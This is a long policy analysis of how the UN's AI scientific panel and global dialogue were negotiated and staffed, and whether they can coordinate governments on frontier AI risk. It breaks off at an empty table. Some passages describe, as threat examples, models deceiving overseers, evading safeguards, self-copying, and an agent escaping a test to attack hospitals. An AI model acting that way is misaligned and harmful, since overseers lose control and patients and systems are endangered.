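# The United Nations scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, and whether they can coordinate on frontier risk

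## Frontier risk, the AI summits and the road to the UN resolution

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance are United Nations bodies. The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, set their terms on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325. The Panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and summarise the science of AI for governments once a year. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. Together they make up the UN track, which produced its first results in July 2026.

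The UN panel and dialogue cover many subjects besides the dangers of the most powerful AI models, including the digital divide and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. Some researchers want the UN track to help states coordinate on those dangers. The opposite worry is that a forum with so many members and aims may leave too little time and attention for the subject and treat it less precisely. Judging between these views requires some idea of what coordination would involve and how far governments had already got with it elsewhere, chiefly at a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023.

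### Frontier AI, frontier risk and five functions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse and plan across many fields, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. In a joint declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The UK government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Because this definition is relative, a model can drop out of the category within a year or two without changing.

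Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from such models, through either misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses a model to carry out a cyberattack or to make a biological or chemical weapon. Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people who run it. The Bletchley governments saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) described both sources more concretely, as a model that gives non-state groups meaningful help towards chemical or biological weapons, and a model that gets round its safeguards, deceives its overseers, or copies and adapts itself without permission. This definition excludes most of what AI policy deals with, such as bias, jobs, copyright and energy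 use. Those harms may be more certain, but they call for other institutions.

A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it everywhere, so no government can manage frontier risk alone. Governments would have to carry out five functions together.

1. Shared assessment: governments work from one account of what the models can do. For example, scientists from thirty countries report on whether current models would help an untrained person to make a dangerous virus, and ministers no longer depend on the word of the company that sells the model.
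2. Agreed limits: governments settle in advance what nobody may release. For example, they agree that a model able to guide a novice through making nerve gas stays off the market until its safeguards hold.
3. Joint testing: public bodies from more than one country examine the same model. For example, a British and a Japanese institute test a new American model for hacking skills before its release and compare results.
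4. Incident notification: a government that learns of a serious failure warns the others. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) escapes from a test in one country and breaks into hospital computers in another, and the first government alerts the second within a day.
5. Checkable commitments: an outsider can find out whether a promise has held. For example, a company undertakes not to train a certain kind of model without safeguards, and foreign inspectors may look at the records of its data centres.

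Shared assessment needs scientists, money and some patience, but limits and outside checks require a government to restrain its own companies, or itself, based on an understanding with rivals.

### What Bletchley and Seoul started

The Bletchley Declaration set an agenda but contained no rules. Its signatories agreed to build a common scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies "across our countries", while accepting that national approaches might differ. The declaration's most unusual feature was that both the United States and China signed it.

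Shared assessment got the firmest start. The British hosts commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair an international review of the evidence. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out its deliberately narrow scope. The review would use existing research to assess the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and would make no policy recommendations. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) had 75 contributing experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The hosts also intended the review to inform a UN advisory body on AI that was then just starting up, so the summit and UN processes were in contact from the beginning.

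A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company units backed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement under which governments and developers would collaborate on testing new models before and after release. The governments also planned to share results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where a model would be available. As its own contribution, Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. China, which had signed the declaration and supported the science report, was not among the ten countries. Politico reported in April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), that three of the four developers that had agreed to give the institute access to their models before release had not yet done so.

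The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to agreed limits, both among companies and among governments. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to define thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, to say how it would stay below them, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the following summit, in France.

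On paper, these are real limits, but they have two weaknesses. Each company sets its own limits, though with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government. Signatories may also withhold details that are commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish, sharing them with governments "as appropriate". An outsider can check whether a framework exists, but it is much harder to establish whether a company followed it on a given day.

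At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work with companies and researchers to identify common thresholds for severe risk, and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) described this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. China attended but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

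Leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had backed the testing statement, also agreed to build an international network of safety institutes. Their text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is the only one of the main Bletchley and Seoul documents that touches on incident notification. The leaders listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps that cooperation "may include", but they did not specify who would do the monitoring or who should be informed, and they set no deadline.

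### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

France hosted the next summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Its statement (AI Action Summit, 2025) covers access to AI, open models, energy, labour markets and investment in public-interest projects. On frontier risk, the signatories only "commend" the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement contains no thresholds and no reference to Bengio's report, which had just been published in full.

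Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended the Paris summit, wrote about it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. He reported that participants presented emerging security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city because the official venue had no place for them, and that the science report was discussed in a back room. He belongs to the community that lost out in Paris, and his account reflects his disappointment. But a second RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, also reports that the programme had no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks at Seoul, and the summit's statement is consistent with both accounts.

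Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, including China and India. The United States and Britain did not, and four more of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the published list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Britain said it declined because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American motive is less clear. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions wide speculation that the reason was the statement's language on diversity and inclusion, and a report in the Times that Washington had wanted no reference to existential risk, the environment or the United Nations.

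A year later, both absentees endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The published list of endorsers comprises 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Such broad support came with weaker wording. At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks, while at New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The words "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration. The closest it comes to a safety measure is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

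The host government announced a set of "Frontier AI Impact Commitments" by leading companies, which share little with Seoul's beyond a similar name. According to IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*, the companies will share anonymised data on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and productivity, and will improve the evaluation of models across languages and contexts. Both commitments are useful, but neither limits what a company may release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes the summit series as moving from the existential risks of frontier systems to the real-world impact of AI.

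The reason the United States signed in New Delhi but not in Paris is open to interpretation. Nawar (2026) argues in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that the Paris text allowed for supranational constraints, while the New Delhi text kept to loose voluntary coordination. Neither text is binding, so legal force cannot explain the difference. However, the Paris text renewed a commitment to set up the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue, and the New Delhi text has no equivalent. This fits both Nawar's reading and the Times report, though it does not settle the question.

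The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about a month after the UN Dialogue meets in New York. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, saw early signs that the Swiss would return to safety and security, but the plans they have announced since are more balanced. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. It does not mention frontier models. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) adds that the framework should stay open to new developments, so the hosts could still return to the subject. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

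### Did the summits drop frontier risk?

The charge is plainly true of the summit texts but less true of the work the summits started, part of which had its own staff, budgets and institutions by the time the hosts lost interest.

| Function | Bletchley and Seoul | Paris and New Delhi texts | Outside the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | Science report under Bengio | No reference to the report | Full report out before Paris; British funding in 2026 |
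| Agreed limits | Company thresholds; plan by 27 countries and the EU for common ones | Paris "notes" the company pledges; no common thresholds | Company frameworks |
| Joint testing | Testing statement, first institutes, plan for a network | Voluntary pool of tools and benchmarks | Institutes and their network |
| Incident notification | One phrase on monitoring | Nothing | No mechanism from the summits |
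| Checkable commitments | Duty to publish frameworks | Nothing new | Publication by the companies themselves |

Shared assessment and joint testing continued. In 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, a Tech Policy Press article by the co-lead of a session at the UN Dialogue, still listed the British-funded safety report among the efforts under way. The safety institutes also kept working, some under new names and with a changed emphasis. Right after Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh had identified them as the place where serious work on frontier risk would continue.

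The plan for common thresholds stalled when France, the host of the next summit, changed the agenda. Companies could write their own frameworks and scientists could finish their report without a summit, but thresholds that bind companies in several countries need governments to agree on them. The ministers had tied their proposals to the meeting in France, and the plan had no other forum. The Paris summit did not interrupt comparable work on incident notification and outside checks, since governments had hardly begun on either and had not taken them up at Seoul.

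### The road through the United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations, and they served in a personal capacity. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024.

The members' main complaint was that many countries were left out of international AI governance. They examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial text, and checked which countries had joined. Seven countries, all members of the G7 group of rich democracies, were party to every initiative, while 118, mainly in the global South, were party to none. The members thought this was both unfair and ineffective, because rules that cover only part of the world will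 not stop a race to the bottom on safety or help with incidents that cross several jurisdictions.

Two of the proposals led directly to the present bodies. One was an independent scientific panel, modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on how AI could serve development, and special reports when new risks emerged. The other was a twice-yearly policy dialogue, with one meeting focused mainly on opportunities and the other mainly on risks.

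Of the five functions, the proposed panel was to perform shared assessment, with a much wider scope than Bengio's. The proposed dialogue was to give states a place to voluntarily share "significant AI incidents" that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of their agencies, which the summits had never offered. A third proposal, for an exchange on AI standards, would have kept a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems. The register could have supported joint testing by giving testers a common vocabulary, but the exchange would not have tested any systems itself.

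Member states took up the two main ideas that same month, September 2024, when they decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wide-ranging agreement on digital cooperation. Agreeing on the terms took almost another year. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and issued a first draft on 28 February 2025, and the Assembly adopted the fifth revision, or a text close to it, that August.

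Governments agreed to create both bodies five months before the Paris summit, so that decision could not have been a response to the summit dropping frontier risk. The governments that signed the summit's statement repeated the promise there, and the terms for the two bodies were drafted afterwards.

The idea that the UN track might replace the summits, or make up for them, arose in two places for different reasons. Many developing countries wanted a UN forum from the start because they had no seat in the others. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the AI negotiations before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He explains that they saw a UN forum as protection against depending on technology and rules they had no part in making. They objected to being excluded, and would have objected just as strongly if the Paris summit had succeeded on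 safety.

People concerned with frontier risk came to support a UN process later. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) discussed a UN scientific process as a companion to Bengio's report and warned that too close a link could slow the report or compromise its independence. Immediately after the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted separate, narrow channels for safety and security, built around the British and American institutes. He made an early form of the dilution argument, that mixing extreme risk with development and inclusion would weaken the results on all of them.

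By January 2026, at least some specialists had become more receptive to UN coordination on frontier risk. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) listed a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework" first among six outcomes that the first two Dialogues should deliver. The Tech Policy Press article, written before the Geneva meeting, called on the UN bodies to bring together safety-science efforts that had been "largely moving in isolation". These are the views of a university centre and one session leader, and are little evidence of how many governments agree.

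### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly may discuss almost any international question, but it can only make recommendations to states on such questions. These recommendations do not legally bind any government, even one that voted for them. The Assembly has stronger powers within the UN itself, where it can create bodies, appoint their members, instruct the Secretary-General to support them, and adopt a budget to which member states must contribute.

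Resolution 79/325 could therefore create the Panel and the Dialogue, but it could not oblige the United States to let foreign experts test a model, China to report a laboratory accident, or any company to keep a model off the market. The Security Council can impose binding obligations on all UN members, but any of its five permanent members, which include both leading AI powers, can veto such a decision. States can also conclude a treaty, and the Assembly may launch the negotiations and adopt the text, but the treaty binds only the states that join it. Over time, resolutions with very wide support may help to show that a rule has become part of customary international law, but this process is slow and poorly suited to models that change every few months.

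The UN track therefore has little more legal force than the summits, whose declarations are also voluntary, but it is more permanent. Each summit host chose its own theme, which allowed France to set aside the Seoul plan for thresholds. The Panel and the Dialogue have a written mandate that no single host can rewrite, though the Assembly will decide whether to keep them when it reviews the Compact in its 2027–28 session.

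## Resolution 79/325 and what its negotiation left out

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the written mandate of the UN track, is four pages long. It has a short preamble and twelve operative paragraphs, the numbered clauses in which the Assembly decides, requests or invites something. Governments took from January to August 2025 to agree on the text. They discarded several drafts, including one under which the Panel would have given early warnings about new AI systems.

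### The Panel and the Dialogue on paper

The Panel must synthesise and analyse existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and deliver one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), it may describe the consequences of a choice but may not tell governments which choice to make. For instance, it could report how often current safeguards fail to stop a model from helping a user make a dangerous virus, but could not recommend that governments keep such models off the market.

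The Panel may include thematic briefs in its annual report "as it deems necessary". It is unclear whether it can publish a brief separately between annual reports. Grammatically, the briefs are part of the report, but *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) describes them as accompanying it. On this looser reading, the Panel could respond to a new model within weeks, whereas on the strict reading it would have to wait almost a year to address a model released just after the report.

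The Panel elects two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs. It can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The Co-Chairs brief the Assembly and "hear views" up to twice a year, and the United Nations (2026) published an automatic transcript of one such meeting, held on 19 June 2026. Governments can comment there but have no right to approve or amend the report, whereas they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The Panel's independence from government approval is probably the best feature of its design for a shared assessment of frontier risk.

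The Dialogue lasts at most two days and takes place alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. It consists of a plenary for all participants, a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. For each Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary.

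The stated aim is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides "between and within countries". The Assembly listed seven themes under that aim: safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems; gaps in capacity; the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI; the compatibility of governance approaches; human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight; and open-source software, open data and open models.

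Frontier risk fits most naturally under "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, but that theme also covers other topics. The phrase goes back to a March 2024 Assembly resolution on non-military AI, which defined it broadly enough to include systems that are explainable, inclusive and oriented towards sustainable development. Mishra and Manger sort the seven themes into three priorities and put safety first, but that ranking is their own. A UN meeting day normally has two three-hour sessions, so splitting both days equally would give each theme about 100 minutes a year, without subtracting time for the opening speeches or the Panel's report.

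The Assembly provided no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily. Mishra and Manger, one of whom works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, pointed out that the UN was cutting its workforce at the time. They expected its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to play a central part in both bodies, but the office had only a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on donations. They wanted clear vetting rules so that technology companies could not turn money into political influence. The resolution requires contributions to be public but has no rule about whose money the UN may accept.

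Under the resolution's last paragraph, the Assembly "may" decide whether to keep the two bodies at the review of the Global Digital Compact, but it does not have to. There is no expiry date, so it is uncertain what would happen if the Assembly did not decide.

### The early warnings that disappeared

The Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors who led the talks, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, started from the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), an outline dated 28 February. It would have had the Panel assess AI's capabilities as well as its risks, look ahead to future developments, and offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". The Panel could also have issued specialised briefs whenever it saw a need.

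The first full draft, known as the zero draft, followed on 19 March. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reproduced the facilitators' clause on the Panel's task in its comments (ICC, 2025). The clause still covered capabilities and called for the Panel to produce "timely and adaptive outputs" that kept up with rapid advances, but it no longer included early warnings.

By 4 June, negotiators had also dropped the references to capabilities and timely outputs. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* limited the Panel to existing research on "opportunities, risks, and impacts", and the adopted text keeps those three terms. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software. The risk also depends on who has access to the model and how good the defences are. The Panel may still write about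 capabilities, because nobody can assess the risk without knowing them. But it is not instructed to track them as they change, and governments cannot count on it for a warning between reports.

The public record does not explain this change. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations only that the second revision combined member states' edits with "bridging proposals" on points of disagreement. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that the revision had fewer details about both bodies than earlier versions. The early warnings may therefore have been cut as part of a general shortening, without anyone specifically opposing them.

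Developing countries' interest in the UN track lay elsewhere, but their statements do not suggest that they were to blame for what the negotiation left out. In February the Group of 77 (2025), the developing-country bloc that negotiates together with China, asked for annual reports on "AI capabilities, risks, and policy gaps", quarterly digests, special reports on emerging trends, and a power to commission new studies. Such a Panel would have been better equipped to follow frontier AI than the one the Assembly created. However, the Group's list of possible topics had five entries under opportunities, two under governance and only one under risks. The Group also wanted a body of government representatives above the scientists.

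The wording on safety and risk barely changed after 4 June. The word "risks" appears once in the second revision and once in the adopted resolution. Governments changed other clauses in the remaining twelve weeks, through a third revision on 24 June and a fourth on 17 July.

| Clause | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Describes the Compact as non-military | Resolution does not cover military AI | Activities of both bodies also limited to non-military AI | As in revision 4 |
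| Size of Panel | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Choice of members | Secretary-General proposes a "closed list", Assembly appoints | "Closed" deleted; at most two per nationality; no UN staff | At most two per affiliation; no clause on nominations by states | At most two per nationality or affiliation; "due consideration" for nominations by states |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
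| Outcome | Chapter in the Compact review | Separate resolution on AI governance | Negotiated declaration | Common understandings, reached through consultations |
| Safety and risk | One theme of six | One theme of seven | One theme of seven | One theme of seven |
| Capacity-building | Two words | Detailed theme and a new paragraph | Same theme, softer paragraph | As in revision 4 |

Capacity-building is the clearest case of a known group of governments demanding a change and getting it. According to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the Group of 77 and China announced in mid-June that they could not support the second revision. They wanted arrangements that would help developing countries shape their own AI policies and laws. A week later, the text on "capacity gaps" had grown from two words to about forty, including a reference to high-performance computing,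 and a new paragraph called on UN agencies to help.

The Dialogue's overall aim also moved towards the Group's position. In the February outline, AI's contribution to the Sustainable Development Goals was one of several functions. In March the Group of 77 insisted that both bodies stay focused on sustainable development, and from the second revision onwards this was the overall purpose of the Dialogue's discussions.

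### The military exclusion

Successive drafts widened the exclusion of military AI. In the second revision, the preamble described the Compact as an agreement about "the non-military domain". The third revision limited the resolution itself to that domain, and the fourth extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", the wording the Assembly adopted. A preamble normally gives background and decides nothing, but a government that wants to keep a subject off the agenda can cite this one.

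The facilitators' covering letters of 4 June and 17 July do not name the governments behind the exclusion of military AI, and the Group of 77's statements of January, February, March and August do not mention the subject.

The exclusion depends on what someone uses AI for, and frontier models have many uses. The Panel may study a case in which criminals use a commercial model to break into a hospital's computers, but not one in which an army's cyber command uses the same model against the same hospital. The model's hacking capability is the same in both cases, and nothing prevents the Panel from describing that capability as a civilian matter. Global Partners Digital warned as early as the second revision, when the wording was mildest, that the limit might exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Its concern was human rights, but the warning applies equally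 to frontier risk.

On a reasonable reading, the mandate's military exclusion still leaves most frontier risk in scope, including criminal misuse and a company's loss of control over its own model. Shared assessment can work within that limit, but checkable commitments are harder to reconcile with it. A promise not to train a certain kind of model achieves little if it doesn't cover models that companies or laboratories train for the armed forces.

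### Who picks the scientists

The procedure for choosing panel members changed with almost every draft. The February outline included a selection committee, which the Group of 77 "strongly" rejected. The group wanted a structure close to the IPCC's, with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and independent scientists in working groups.

The facilitators tried to accommodate both sides. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a proposed two-tier Panel, with an Expert Committee of 20 appointed by the Secretary-General and an Advisory Committee of 40 elected by the Assembly. In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven civil society organisations and three individual experts objected that the elected committee could "mediate or neutralise" what the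 experts wrote.

The first revision, of 15 May, replaced the two tiers with a single Panel of 40 and had an Independent Appointment Committee choose its members. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), member states would have nominated half of that committee's 20 members and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half. Global Partners Digital welcomed this idea and called the second revision, which dropped it, "a clear regression".

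In the second revision and every later text, the Secretary-General draws up a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. The list has exactly as many names as there are seats, so the Assembly cannot choose among candidates without amending it. The Group of 77 did not get the government plenary it wanted, but it gained some influence over nominations, which it had named in August as one of its main priorities. The adopted text restored the clause on nominations by member states, which the fourth revision had omitted, but not the phrase "other nominations" that accompanied it in June. Individuals can still answer the open call.

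In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, Rahimi-Midani (2025) reports that Iran wanted the selection of panel members to remain "firmly under the authority of Member States", and that others quietly agreed. Rahimi-Midani also criticises the limit of two members per nationality or affiliation because it could exclude leading scientists, especially those with two nationalities or several employers.

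The nationality limit allows at most two Americans and two Chinese among the panel's 40 members, although companies in these two countries build most of the leading models. This leaves the panel with less knowledge of frontier risk, but governments elsewhere are more likely to trust a report that neither country's scientists dominate. Informal consultation of outside experts can make up for part of the missing knowledge if people inside the companies are willing to talk.

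### A resolution, then a declaration, then common understandings

The most contested question for anyone hoping for agreed limits was what the Dialogue should produce. In its February statement, the Group of 77 wanted the meetings to lead to policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks and mechanisms for cooperation, with a separate track in which governments could discuss voluntary commitments. The signatories of the civil society letter did not want governments to use the Dialogue to regulate AI through negotiated texts, because they thought this would duplicate other UN work. They also feared that the process as drafted would legitimise repressive uses of technology. That fear is understandable in a forum that includes many authoritarian states, but a Dialogue without negotiated outcomes cannot set limits on frontier models.

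The second revision provided for a chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact. The third replaced the chapter with a separate General Assembly resolution, to be ready before the review. CADE reports that this idea was contentious. The fourth revision replaced the resolution with a declaration, still to be produced through "intergovernmental negotiations". Under the adopted text, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue instead hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings", which will feed into the review.

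None of these options would have been binding, but a resolution would have given governments a formal text to cite, and dissenting states would have had to vote against it or let it pass. The declaration in the fourth revision had another advantage. It was to be "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders", so companies that develop frontier models could have signed it, as some signed the commitments at Seoul. The adopted version allows stakeholders to contribute to the common understandings but does not provide for them to endorse the result.

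On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández placed the fourth revision under a silence procedure, so it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. A delegation evidently objected, because a fifth revision, dated 1 August, accompanied the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025). Compared with the July draft, the adopted text restores nominations by states, as the Group of 77 wanted, but weakens the outcome clause, despite the group's wish for "a clear outcome for the dialogue". This looks like a trade between governments with different complaints, though the changes do not show which governments were on the other side.

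### What adoption without a vote meant

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote. Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), took this as a sign of broad support and a commitment to work together. Rahimi-Midani went further and wrote that all 193 member states had reached consensus.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, which means only that no government asked for one. There is no list of the governments that supported it, and no list of sponsors either, because the President of the General Assembly submitted the draft. A government can let a text pass because it agrees, because it does not care, or because it thinks the text is not worth a fight.

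The United States chose not to demand a vote on the AI resolution, though it was willing to vote alone. On the same day, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its consent to the AI resolution was weak and did not last. In February 2026, the United States voted against the appointment of the Panel's members and, as Newsday reported, called the Panel "a significant overreach".

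Supporters welcomed the resolution for different reasons. The European Union stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the role of non-governmental participants. The Group of 77 saw it as a "balanced and forward-looking foundation". Mishra and Manger praised its explicit mandates, timelines and outputs, which they contrasted with the vague commitments common in multilateral agreements. Their praise is fair for the institutions themselves, because anyone can check whether the Panel has published its report and the Dialogue has met. But the resolution is much less precise about what either should achieve.

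Rahimi-Midani complained that in eight months the negotiators had invited civil society, academia and industry only twice, for a couple of hours each time. The official calendar, the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, also lists two stakeholder sessions, on 18 February and 2 April. Mishra and Manger called the wait until the first Dialogue in 2026 "an eternity in AI timelines" and wanted the UN to build on the AI summits and the network of safety institutes. None of these critics, and neither of the civil society groups, complained that the text lacked thresholds, model tests or incident reports to address frontier risk.

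### The mandate against the five functions

The Assembly granted only one of the five functions, shared assessment, and in a reduced form. The Panel can gather what others have found about frontier models and publish it without government approval. It cannot test a model, require a company to provide data or, on a plain reading of the resolution, commission new research. Companies know most about their newest models before release, when little independent research exists, so a panel limited to existing research will usually lag behind the newest models.

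The resolution leaves room for agreed limits and joint testing only if it is read broadly. The common understandings must deal with "priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", and governments could name thresholds for severe risk as one of those areas. This would revive the Seoul plan for common thresholds, but only if governments that never joined that plan agreed to it. The Dialogue could help testers compare their methods, since its themes include the compatibility of governance approaches. National institutes would still do the testing, because neither UN body has laboratories or any right of access to models.

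The resolution does not provide for incident notification. The UN advisory body's idea of voluntary incident sharing does not appear in the February outline or in the second, third or fourth revisions. Governments may "share best practices and lessons learned" at the Dialogue, which could include accounts of incidents, but they can only use a yearly meeting to review past events. The resolution does not set up the phone line and on-duty staff that a government would need if a runaway AI agent were attacking its hospitals.

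The mandate also does not provide for checkable commitments. Governments can discuss them under the theme of "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight", but no state or company promises anything about its models, and no one has the authority to inspect. The resolution requires disclosures only about the UN track itself: Panel members must declare their interests, and voluntary contributions must be public.

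## How the Panel's 40 members were chosen, and why the United States objected

Under Resolution 79/325, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the Panel's members and the General Assembly appointed them. The process took less than five months, from the call for candidates in September 2025 to the appointment on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

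### From 2,600 candidates to 40 names

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) ran from 25 September to 31 October and asked for outstanding expertise in AI, its applications, or related fields such as ethics, law and risk assessment. Candidates applied with a form and a CV for an unpaid post. The call listed safety and alignment (the work of making a model behave as people intend) as one of many fields, so specialists in frontier risk competed with specialists in agriculture and transport.

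The United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies then reviewed the candidates. Guterres called this an "independent review" in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. It may have been independent of governments, but it was hardly independent of the UN. The digital office now coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO.

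The United Nations lists the selection criteria as expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, geographical and gender balance, a mix of developed and developing countries, and "due consideration" for nominations by governments. It does not explain how the reviewers weighed these criteria against each other, how many names they passed to Guterres, or which candidates governments had nominated.

Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. Governments then had eight days to decide whether to accept all 40 names as a package.

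### The vote of 12 February

The United States asked for a recorded vote, which makes each state's position public. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. According to AP (2026), American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The Panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

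Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. He is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned Russian bank, and the Ukrainian representative saw a potential conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose him and still support the other 39. The United Nations account has no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

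The United States voted against the 40 members, including two Americans. It was not obstructing UN appointments in general, since at the same meeting the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to a UN oversight unit without holding a vote.

### Who the members are

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany and one from each of the rest. Maria Ressa, a member, told the Assembly in June that they came from 33 countries, which does not match the list. Nineteen members are women and 21 are men.

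The table below assigns each person to one group, based on the main field in their official biography. Yoshua Bengio is the exception. His biography does not mention safety, but he chairs the international safety report that began at Bletchley and founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design.

| Main field | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
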